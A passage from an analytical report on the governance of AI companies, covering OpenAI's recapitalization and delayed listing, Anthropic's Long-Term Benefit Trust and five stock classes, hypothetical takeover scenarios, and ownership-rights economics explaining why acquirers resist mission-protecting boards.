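Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, claims that OpenAI has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The claim is plausible when OpenAI is compared with other companies. Google's stockholders elect its board, as is usual, and few companies give a charity's committee the power to stop a product.

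The restructuring looks worse when compared with OpenAI's own past, when the mission came before profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. The coalition thinks the mission-only rule and the power to halt releases matter most, more than the size of the foundation's stake. That seems right, as long as someone applies the rule and uses the power.

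Other critics focus mainly on the money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the exchange a theft from the public, argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, according to Transformer. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms, and California based its agreement not to object on the exchange being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. But outsiders can't easily check Mowshowitz's claim, because neither state's account gives a value for the profits above the caps that the nonprofit gave up, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

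The warrant may also affect the foundation's judgment. It requires a tenfold rise in the share price, which would make the company worth about $5 trillion even if OpenAI issued no new shares. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this will lead the foundation to favor speed over caution. OpenAI's description makes this slightly less concerning, because the payout depends on the share price at the end of the fifteen years, so the foundation gains nothing extra from reaching the target early. But the foundation still has a reason to want OpenAI to be extremely valuable by 2040.

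### The lawsuit and the delayed listing

Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether the nonprofit's directors had the right to make this exchange. In March 2025 the judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case went on, and OpenAI completed it before the trial. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the new structure stayed in place. The attorneys general are now the outsiders best placed to raise that question. According to Bracy, whose coalition has campaigned against the restructuring, California's attorney general has confirmed that his office is still investigating OpenAI.

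The recapitalization also allowed OpenAI to go public, but the company keeps postponing the listing. After OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year". The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* quotes him as saying there might be good reasons to stay private while AI changed the world in surprising ways. In September OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that the company was prioritizing safety.

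Valuation is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* summarizes a June New York Times report that Altman had rejected any valuation below that figure as a "nonstarter", while his advisers worried about weak technology markets. Both reasons may be genuine, but the reported disagreement over price came three months before the announcement about safety.

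OpenAI has since had trouble raising money privately. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. In September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and planning to list in the first half of 2027. One adviser to wealthy clients said none of them was interested, according to finanzen.at's *OpenAI-IPO auf wackligem Fundament* (2026).

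A company this short of money may have to offer investors better terms, as OpenAI did in 2024. New shares would reduce the foundation's percentage of the profits but not its right to appoint directors, and OpenAI can't weaken that right without the foundation's approval and notice to California. Investors could still ask the foundation to approve such a change. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will both survive a listing. Bracy wants US securities regulators to pause or restrict the sale until OpenAI has fully disclosed how the foundation could use its control.

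## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they are meant to control. Anthropic tried to avoid that problem by having a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect most of its directors, now four of seven. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. But since Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders have held a majority of the votes on most other questions, so the mission depends on them as well as on the trust.

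### A purpose instead of beneficiaries

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries. If Ruth and Imran, the founders of the invented start-up Petrel, put their shares in trust for their children, the trustees must look after the shares for the children, who can sue them if they don't. A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. Courts traditionally allowed purpose trusts for charities, which a public official can supervise, but were reluctant to allow them for other aims because nobody could hold the trustees to their task. Delaware's statute lets the trust's founding document name someone to enforce it. The document for Anthropic's trust names the company itself and its long-standing stockholders, even though the trustees are supposed to restrain their pursuit of profit.

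The trust has the same purpose as Anthropic, which is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to make sure the company combines this mission with profit and the interests of the people it affects. They have no legal duty to put safety first. OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' returns when deciding safety questions, but an Anthropic trustee may be doing the job properly even if they accept an early release because the company needs the revenue.

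### The 2023 design

Anthropic's founders had planned for such a body from the beginning. The documents for its first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. Anthropic used the delay to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. In 2023 it replaced the committee with the trust and issued the trust a new class of shares, called Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of the directors.

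Anthropic announced that the trust would have five members with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its board chose the first five after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organization
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
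- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Before electing a successor, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but management can't impose a candidate.

The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as its products begin to affect society. The gradual start also gave it time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online discussion of the company's charter, the charter set the last stage for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever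 came first. Anthropic raised more than that in a single year, so the trust probably gained the right to elect a majority long before 2027.

Filling the seats took longer. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, found it hard to work out which directors the company was counting, because it hadn't said who appointed some of them. The majority lasted until May 22, when Jay Kreps left the board. By Kingston's count, the remaining six directors were evenly split between the trust's choices and the stockholders'.

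The trust had also changed by the middle of 2026, when Kingston could find only three trustees: Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. Christiano and Matheny had left, and Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kingston thinks the three represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the risk of losing control of AI less so. Bernanke takes that risk seriously, since he endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but that alone doesn't qualify him to judge whether a laboratory's tests for it are any good.

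### Could stockholders abolish the trust?

Anthropic deliberately made it possible to undo the arrangement. The trustees could change the trust's powers with the stockholders' agreement or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors' agreement. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change them without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", reasoning that nobody gets such a design right the first time, so stockholders needed a way out if the trustees behaved badly. The required supermajority would rise as the trust became more powerful and the company learned how well the trust worked.

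Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that this provision might make the trust powerless. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority, so outsiders couldn't rule out that a few investors could abolish the trust at will. The trustees might also hesitate to oppose investors who could remove their powers, even if the investors never did so. Amazon and Google were the obvious concern because they had supplied most of Anthropic's recent funding.

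One concern in the debate that followed was that an activist investor could buy enough stock to override the trust, replace Anthropic's managers with people who cared more about profit, wait for the share price to rise, and sell. A possible remedy was to make each shareholder's votes on overriding the trust proportional to the square root of their shares. An investor with 10,000 times as many shares as an employee would then have only 100 times as many votes, and overriding the trustees would require agreement among many independent people.

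Anthropic's answer to the worry about Amazon and Google was that neither owned voting shares, as TIME reported in 2024, so their holdings wouldn't count towards a supermajority. The percentages also became known. By late 2025, overriding the trust took either 85% of all voting stock or the combined consent of three groups. Those groups were the holders of 75% of the founders' shares, of half the preferred stock from Anthropic's first large funding round, and of 75% of the other voting preferred stock. (Preferred stock is the kind that venture investors usually receive.)

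The trust had too much protection to be called "powerless." To overcome it, an activist would have had to buy nearly all the voting shares or win over the founders. The trust was much more exposed to the founders and their investors acting together. They would be most likely to agree to do so if the company ran short of money, when the trustees might be the only people arguing for caution.

### Five classes of stock

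On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the company to potential stockholders. The prospectus lists five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters | None |
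| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain special matters | None |

Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, hold Class N stock in Anthropic, which lets them profit from the company without voting on its directors. If they sell the shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and regain their voting rights. OpenAI also has a Class N stock, but it carries control of the board.

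Class F and Class A shareholders together elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Class F has 50.1% of that vote, so the founders decide who fills those seats. Two of the three directors are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Founder LLC has seven members with one vote each, so any four can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Issuing more Class A stock doesn't reduce the 50.1%. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, isn't a member of the LLC. Members can lose their place if they quit, die, sell too many shares or give the company cause to remove them. The share begins to lapse when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Because successors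 count, it could outlast the founders' careers.

The prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of the seven founders, including some options and other stock awards. At the offering price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. Together the holdings came to about 9% of the company, but the founders have kept a majority of the general votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes Dario Amodei's stake as one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public.

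Anthropic says that no public company has had quite this structure before, though parts of it are familiar. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares it with the New York Times Company, where a family trust owns almost all of the class of stock that elects about 70% of the directors. The Times trust serves the family, which shares in the newspaper's profits, whereas Anthropic's trustees neither gain nor lose money when the share price changes.

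### Did the supermajority provision survive?

The power to overrule the trust remains in some form. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. The old voting test almost certainly had to change, because it gave separate votes to holders of preferred stock, which normally turns into common stock when a company lists. It is less certain how large a majority the founders and employees now need, or whether public stockholders have a say.

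The employees' role seems to explain Class E, which otherwise has little purpose. According to Mowshowitz, employees hold it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most votes to people who will keep less of any rise in the share price. It may also favor employees who took Anthropic's mission seriously when they joined. But employees still work for the founders, and many are their friends or close colleagues. If the founders fell out with the trust, the staff would probably hear the founders' side first.

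The change moves much of the power to override the trust from venture investors to people inside the company. That makes Stein-Perlman's original fear less likely to come true, because an outside investor can't simply buy Class E votes on the market. But it doesn't protect the trust from Anthropic's own leaders.

Investors accepted this governance structure. Anthropic raised its record $81.3 billion by selling roughly 5% of the company, after warning buyers in the prospectus that they could not change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* had reported that the company hoped to sell about $100 billion of stock at a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The offering came in at the bottom of that valuation range. Investors may have wanted a discount for their lack of control, but Anthropic's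 growth had also slowed in the third quarter, so it is unclear how much the governance structure affected the price.

### A hostile bid

Suppose a large technology company offers twice the market price for Anthropic's stock, and the founders, the board and the trust oppose the bid. Most public stockholders accept. Amazon and Google also sell, and their Class N shares convert to Class A once the buyer owns them.

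The buyer now owns about nine-tenths of the claim on Anthropic's profits but can't elect any directors. Class A stock has 49.9% of the general votes in total, however many shares there are, and the founders still own some of it. The Class F share outvotes the Class A stock in every election for the three general seats, and the trust still fills the other four. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer (a public offer to buy stock directly from shareholders) harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Few investors would finance a tender offer that left the buyer unable to elect a director.

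The buyer would do better to try persuading the founders. If four of the seven agreed, they could use the Class F share to elect the buyer's candidates to three seats. The buyer would still be one seat short of a majority, and the trust would have no reason to help. The four founders would then have to persuade the employees to join them in overruling the trust.

A buyer could also try to buy the founders' own stock. At twice the offering price, each founder who refused would give up a gain of about $20 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, so most of that gain would go to causes they care about, which could make the offer harder to turn down. But anyone who sold too many shares could lose their place in Founder LLC, and if five left without successors, the Class F share would begin to lapse. The buyer's Class A stock would then carry the ordinary votes.

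Anthropic has prepared for that possibility. Once Class F is gone, the company will switch to a staggered board, so that stockholders can't replace all the general directors at one meeting. The delay adds little while the trust keeps its four seats, because a buyer who won the other three would still be in a minority. The delay would matter if the Class T stock had also lost its power. In that case, according to KSL, Anthropic's governing documents would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit. But those provisions only require directors to balance the mission against stockholders' returns, and the new owner would choose the directors.

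So the trust would be the main defense after Class F lapsed, and its strength would depend on whether ordinary stockholders could then override it. If a large enough majority of Class A votes were sufficient, a buyer could override the trust by buying enough stock, which is roughly what the activist in the 2024 debate was supposed to do. That would not work if the trustees' consent were always required.

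### A friendly merger

An acquisition would be much simpler if the founders supported it. Anthropic's board would have to approve the merger, and then the stockholders would vote. Class F covers general stockholder matters, which would normally include a merger. Any four founders could therefore supply the majority that Delaware law requires, or block the merger, even if every public investor disagreed with them.

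The board vote would be harder to win. If all seven directors attended, the buyer would need four votes. The three general directors, two of whom are founders, could approve the merger with the support of one trust-elected director, but the trust can remove that director. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly change the company, so the trustees would have a chance to step in before the vote.

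The 2023 documents gave the trust notice of major transactions, but public descriptions mention no veto over them. In the current structure, Class T generally has no vote on stockholder matters either, according to NDTV Profit. Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights. Courts have held that a merger can do the same harm without a class vote unless the charter requires one. Charters often do, and Anthropic's lawyers tested the design for ways around it. Without such a clause, the trust would have to protect itself through the directors it elects.

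The founders and the trust could together approve a sale to almost anyone, including a buyer who planned to abandon safety work. The trust's four directors would have enough votes to approve the sale on the board, and the Class F share would have enough to approve it among stockholders. Public stockholders might sue for a better price, but they would be less likely to complain that the buyer was careless. The public benefit corporation statute's safe harbor would also protect directors who had followed a careful procedure.

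The trustees would also breach their duty if they knowingly helped sell the company to a buyer who would drop its mission. The company could sue them, but its board would have just approved the sale. Long-standing stockholders could also sue, but they would have just made a lot of money from the sale. California's attorney general must get 21 days' notice before the OpenAI Foundation consents to a sale of OpenAI, but no official is responsible for assessing whether a sale of Anthropic would serve humanity.

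A sale like this doesn't seem likely soon. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to run their own company, and the trustees would receive nothing for giving up their power. A sale would become more likely if Anthropic were losing to its competitors. The founders and trustees could then believe that the mission had a better chance inside a richer company, as DeepMind's founders did when they sold to Google.

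### If the trust thinks a model is unsafe

The trust's everyday usefulness depends less on takeovers than on what happens when Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees can't forbid the release, order more tests, or dismiss Dario Amodei. They can elect most of the directors, but directors must use their own judgment rather than follow the trustees' instructions.

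The trustees would first have to find out about the problem. Their 2023 agreement with Anthropic lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Even with this right, the trustees would need to know what to ask for, and a part-time trustee without a technical background could easily miss a weakness in a safety test. OpenAI's directors had a similar difficulty in 2023, when they depended for information about risks on a chief executive they didn't trust.

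The trustees could then take their concerns to the board. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If the directors agreed with the trustees, the board could delay the release. If they didn't, the trustees could remove up to four of them and elect replacements who agreed. Four votes out of seven would be enough to stop the release, and to replace Amodei if he refused to cooperate.

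Removing most of a public company's board over one product would be an extreme step. The trustees would have to find qualified replacements quickly and probably in secret. They might also act too late. Customers use Anthropic's models on servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners, so a new board could withdraw a model after release, but it couldn't undo an attack that someone had already planned with it.

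The trust's power to replace directors might achieve more as a threat than in use, because directors who know they can be replaced may ask harder questions about a release. Anthropic seems to have had this in mind in 2023, when it wrote that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions. It expected the board to make the most consequential decisions and the trustees to concentrate on long-range matters, such as making sure that leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks and not just to reach the market first.

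It is less clear whether managers must bring such a decision to the board. Stokel-Walker found no plain answer in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful and potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told him he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement that managers defer to the board. OpenAI's safety committee, by comparison, has a contractual right to halt a release. Anthropic could give the trust or its own committee the same right without changing who elects the board.

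Whoever made the decision would also have to consider Anthropic's spending commitments. The company has promised to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, including $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. It can't cancel most of these contracts, so it must pay even if it has no new model to sell. The trust can choose directors who don't care about the share price, but they would still need to make sure Anthropic could pay.

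If the trustees did replace the board, the founders couldn't remove the new directors, because only the trust can do that without cause. But they could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust, or threaten to leave with their staff, as Altman and OpenAI's employees did. Amazon and Google already run Anthropic's models in their data centers, and either could afford to hire the people who built them.

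### Protection from buyers and from founders

Anthropic is much better protected against an outside buyer than against its own founders. A buyer would have to win over both the founders and the trustees, because it can't outvote either group and neither is obliged to sell. The founders control the stockholder vote, choose three directors and run the company, and the trustees depend on the company for information.

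Anthropic's founders also have some influence over who becomes a director or trustee. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. It has used this exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee. Anthropic's board, which included founders, also chose the first trustees. Frazier calls the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' role in choosing the trustees could help preserve the mission but also raises doubts about the trustees' independence.

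There is a case for trusting the founders more than part-time trustees. They understand the technology far better and gave up positions at OpenAI to start a company with different priorities. They also have to agree among themselves, since Amodei has only one of the seven votes on the Class F share, whereas Musk holds concentrated power at SpaceX. The prospectus gives examples of restraint, such as Anthropic's decision to use its computers for research and safety instead of building image and video generators. Someone who thinks investors are the main danger might reasonably want the founders to have even more power.

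The founders could be careful without the trust, which was supposed to help in case they stopped being careful or misjudged how careful they were being. Even after giving away what they have pledged, each would have about $4 billion in stock at the offering price. They have also argued from the beginning that Anthropic must stay among the leaders in AI to have any influence on safety. People who sincerely believe that can justify releasing almost any model a little early. A trustee without stock or a career at the company is better placed to notice when the founders are not being careful enough, if the trustee knows enough to disagree with them.

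If the founders' share lapses, the employees' Class E shares will expire with it, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees do not have to choose successors who know more about AI than they do.

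## Why acquirers resist these structures

Google refused to let DeepMind become independent, OpenAI's investors pressed it to drop its profit caps, and Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost their seats under a new parent company. One argument would explain all three:

1. A company's buyer pays largely for the right to make decisions that no contract foresaw.
2. An outside board takes away some of those decisions, and a cap on returns takes away some of the money they could earn.
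3. If the technology succeeds, it becomes central to the buyer's own products, so these losses grow.
4. The buyer's directors answer to their own stockholders, who would bear the losses.
5. The buyer will therefore refuse such a protection, or accept it and wear it down.

The conclusion is too strong. Several buyers and investors have accepted limits, and the economics behind the argument suggests that buyers would often pay less rather than refuse to buy.

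### What an owner buys

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, begin with the problem that it is hard to write a contract that covers everything that might happen. Suppose a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, and the book sells so well that the publisher wants more. If the contract doesn't cover a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do one and can charge more for it. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right, the right to make any decision about an asset that the contract hasn't given to someone else, and they define ownership as holding those rights.

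This makes it hard for a buyer to promise restraint. A buyer can't commit to intervening only when it would help, because nobody can list in advance the decisions that will come up. In 2014 Google could promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use because both sides could foresee that risk, but they could hardly have written terms for Gemini that far ahead.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, argue that a company can get a share of another's profits by contract and needs to own the other company only if it wants control. They illustrate the value of control with a chef who could spend 100 learning a cuisine that a tycoon would value at 240. The chef can cook it only on one particular yacht and only for the tycoon. The chef and the tycoon can't set a price beforehand, so the chef will have to bargain once he has the skill, and he will split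 the 240 equally with everyone whose cooperation he needs.

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon. He would get 80, less than his training costs, so he doesn't train. If the tycoon owns it, the chef needs only the tycoon, because skippers are easy to replace. He gets 120 and trains.

Giving an outsider a veto over the tycoon's yacht would cut the chef's share back to 80. Hart and Moore conclude more generally that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset. They add that outsiders with no part in the business should have no control at all, provided the people inside it can settle ownership by lottery if necessary. On this reasoning, neither a trust nor independent directors should have a veto at an AI company.

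Hart and Moore's model counts only the gains of people who take part in the bargaining and leaves out harm to anyone else. AI companies set up outside boards because they think other people could get hurt. The model therefore explains why a buyer would object to an outside veto, but it doesn't show that the public would be better off without one. Hart and Moore also acknowledge that their rule against giving more than one party a veto can fail when people invest in the asset itself and not just in their own skills. Much of the spending on an AI model is investment in the asset itself.

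Trustees without a financial stake also differ from the skipper, who would agree for a third of the money. A buyer doesn't have to share its profits with them, but it can't pay them to change their minds either. In both papers, the parties can always agree on a deal that saves a profitable opportunity, whereas a trustee's refusal may be final.

### What a veto does to the price

Suppose the search company values Petrel, the invented start-up, at $1 billion. Of that, $600 million comes from selling the current model. The other $400 million comes from a 50% chance that some unforeseen use will turn up. That use would bring in $1.2 billion but require $400 million of new data centers, for a net value of $800 million.

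Now suppose Petrel has a trust that can forbid new uses, and the search company expects it to refuse one in four. If the trust decides before anyone builds the data centers, the veto costs the buyer $100 million on average (0.5 × 0.25 × $800 million), so a rational buyer would pay at most $900 million. If the trust decides only afterward, a refusal also wastes the $400 million spent on the data centers. The average cost of the veto rises to $150 million (0.5 × 0.25 × $1.2 billion), and the highest price falls to $850 million. Buyers should therefore object less to a board that decides early and by known rules.

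A cap lowers the price only if the company might earn enough to reach it. Without a cap, Petrel's owner would collect $600 million if no new use appears and $1.4 billion if one does. A cap of $1.1 billion would reduce the average of the two from $1 billion to $850 million. A cap of $2 billion would not change the average, because neither outcome reaches it.

A large buyer may also worry that a dispute would hurt its other businesses. Fried and Reiter point out that during the dispute over sales in the West Bank, Unilever lost far more market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth, though the dispute can't explain all of that loss. If the search company saw a 5% chance that a public fight with Petrel's trust would cost it $2 billion elsewhere, it would take another $100 million off its offer.

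The search company could still buy Petrel. If every bidder dislikes the trust equally, they all offer $100 million less, so the sellers pay for the protection and the winner does as well as it would have without the trust. Ruth and Imran, Petrel's founders, would lose $60 million on their 60% of the shares and might think the trust worth it. The venture fund would lose $40 million and get nothing it wanted in return, so Petrel's investors may fight the trust harder than the buyer does. If Petrel is an ordinary corporation, the Revlon rule may also stop its directors from accepting a lower price for the public's sake.

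The trust might even raise the price. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Petrel's best researchers would quit if it had no trust, which would cost the buyer $600 million. Petrel would then be worth $880 million without the trust and $900 million with it. Grossman and Hart argue more generally that a buyer who takes control from the people running a business also weakens their incentive to put effort into it.

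They find support for this in American insurance, where some agents own their list of clients and can move them to another insurer. These agents brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where renewals depend heavily on the agent's service, but about 12% in life insurance, where customers seldom switch. Insurers seem to have left control of the lists with agents where the agents' effort mattered most.

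If Ruth and Imran ask for a trust after the search company has already paid $1 billion for Petrel without one, the buyer can no longer reduce the price. Agreeing would mean giving them $100 million of its own value. DeepMind's founders were in Ruth and Imran's position from 2015.

### How well the argument fits the cases

Google's purchase of DeepMind fits the claim that buyers pay for the right to make unforeseen decisions, because DeepMind's value in 2014 depended almost entirely on what it might do later. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI fits less well. Microsoft expected to make most of its money by selling cloud computing, and it could secure those sales by contract, as Hart and Moore's distinction would predict. But it also obtained approval rights over OpenAI's major decisions.

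Outside boards have taken decisions away from owners and investors. Ben & Jerry's directors announced the end of a license that Unilever wanted to continue, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. The profit caps had no such immediate effect.

DeepMind is the best evidence that buyers resist more as the technology becomes more important to them, since the laboratory went on to build Gemini. But Unilever fought Ben & Jerry's board even though ice cream was never as central to its business. Unilever could also spin off the brand, which Google can't do with Gemini. After the spin-off, as Fried and Reiter note, the directors' decisions could no longer affect Unilever.

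The step about stockholders is the weakest in the argument. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes two reasons Hart and Zingales give for why directors put profit first. Directors fear that a more ruthless bidder will take over if they don't, and they believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize stockholders' value. Fear of a takeover can't explain Google's refusal, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a majority of Alphabet's votes. Google's leaders had their own plans for AI and would have wanted to keep DeepMind even if they had owned every share. The argument doesn't need this step, since anyone who controls a valuable technology has a reason to keep it.

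### Limits that buyers and investors accepted

| Limit | Who faced it | Outcome | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent board for mission and brand | Unilever, 2000 | Accepted | Rival offer; Unilever kept finance and operations |
| No military use; ethics board | Google, 2014 | Accepted | Rival bidders; little immediate cost |
| Capped return and no board seat | Microsoft, 2019 | Accepted | Minority stake; high cap; cloud sales outside the cap |
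| Stock without general voting rights | Amazon and Google, at Anthropic | Accepted | Minority stakes; no limit on profits |
| Independence for DeepMind | Google, 2015–2021 | Refused | Google already owned the company |
| Capped returns | OpenAI's investors, 2024 | Pressed for removal | OpenAI needed money; caps within sight |
| Independent directors' seats | Magnum, 2025–2026 | Directors lost them | New parent company; lawsuit continues |

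Competition among buyers helped DeepMind's founders get their conditions, but it doesn't explain how Ben & Jerry's directors got much stronger terms from a weaker position. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever agreed to the board "to seal the deal". Unilever may also have valued the board somewhat, because customers bought the ice cream partly for its politics and the old directors knew how to protect that reputation. Like the insurers, Unilever could leave control with people it thought would use it better.

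Because AI researchers were scarce, DeepMind's founders also had some bargaining power. But Google depended on DeepMind's researchers throughout the later talks and still refused the founders' terms. The scarcity probably does more to explain why Google kept negotiating for six years than which terms it would accept.

A minority investor gives up less than an acquirer by accepting limits on control, because it wasn't going to run the company anyway. When Amazon and Google accepted such limits at Anthropic, each could see that its competitor had no general votes either. Having no votes may also have made it harder for competition regulators to treat their investments as mergers. But OpenAI's minority investors were impatient with such limits in 2024. Grossman and Hart suggest one reason why. Managers who keep all the control may use it to divert benefits from investors, so investors will hold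 back money unless they get some control themselves.

The limits had little effect on Google and Microsoft when they accepted them. In 2014 there was no AGI for an ethics board to control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculated that a cap of 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion would allow a return of $1.3 trillion, so OpenAI would have to become one of the world's largest companies before the cap mattered. Microsoft's actual cap was much lower, though in 2019 the company's chief financial officer still doubted that it was very constraining. Investors pressed to remove the caps once OpenAI looked capable of reaching them.

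The cases also suggest that acquirers and investors object to different things. Google let DeepMind lose money for years but wouldn't give up control of it. OpenAI's investors got rid of the caps and then kept investing in a company whose directors a foundation appoints. Anthropic's public stockholders bought shares that can't decide a vote. One would expect this from Hart and Moore's distinction, since an investor mainly wants profit and an acquirer wants to decide what happens to the technology. OpenAI's first plan in 2024 is an exception, because it would also have ended the nonprofit's control.

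### Other explanations

DeepMind founders Hassabis and Suleyman may have wanted independence less than their proposals suggested. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reports, from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the company go. But Hassabis also wanted to build AGI first, and Google could pay for it. Mallaby told Axios that Hassabis's critics think his desire to win the race distorts DeepMind's mission. Google would not have had to resist very hard if winning mattered more to him than independence.

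Google's ownership has also protected DeepMind from some commercial pressure. Hassabis told Axios that he felt no immediate need to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money, while OpenAI was testing advertisements and projecting a $14 billion loss for 2026. A founder who fears that investors will rush a product may reasonably prefer one rich owner to constant fundraising, though that owner can later decide to apply the same pressure.

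Google seems to have objected to losing control of DeepMind, not just to poorly drafted proposals. The proposals were vague, especially about how an independent DeepMind would raise money, and a careful buyer might refuse to hand over a laboratory on those terms without objecting to outside oversight in principle. But Google had six years to propose clearer terms, and it ended up with an ethics board made up mostly of its own executives.

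Protections can also weaken without an acquirer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies guarded against ordinary shareholders but exposed themselves to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. OpenAI's staff had good reason to want Altman back in 2023, whatever Microsoft thought. Hart and Moore's account of control helps explain the staff's power. Hart and Moore expect workers to act partly in the interest of whoever owns the assets they need, because that owner can shut them out. OpenAI's board could appoint the chief executive, but it could not stop the staff from using the same models in Microsoft's data centers.

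The strongest objection to outside boards is that they may make worse decisions than the buyer would. Fried and Reiter call their members "agents without principals", meaning they act on others' behalf but answer to nobody. A company can tie managers' pay to profit but can't tie pay to benefiting humanity, so outside directors may do too much as well as too little. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose such boards deliberately unless investors can remove them.

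That prediction rests on two troubled cases, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Charitable foundations also control large companies such as Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, and research that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes has found foundation-owned companies relatively profitable. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors stay separate from managers but think of themselves as owners. Evidently, a board can be competent without being elected by investors. But Fried and Reiter can reply that Novo Nordisk's mission fits well with its investors' interests. Other companies under mission-driven control, such as Bosch and Patagonia, have no outside investors to disappoint. An AI company's board may have to turn down enormous profits, and these examples are weak evidence of how well it would do so.

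The objection is a good reason to give an outside board narrow powers and published standards, and to let someone with no claim on the profits remove directors who abuse those powers. But it doesn't justify leaving everything to the buyer, because the buyer answers to people who will collect the profits and suffer only a small part of any harm.

### When founders can get a protection, and when they lose it

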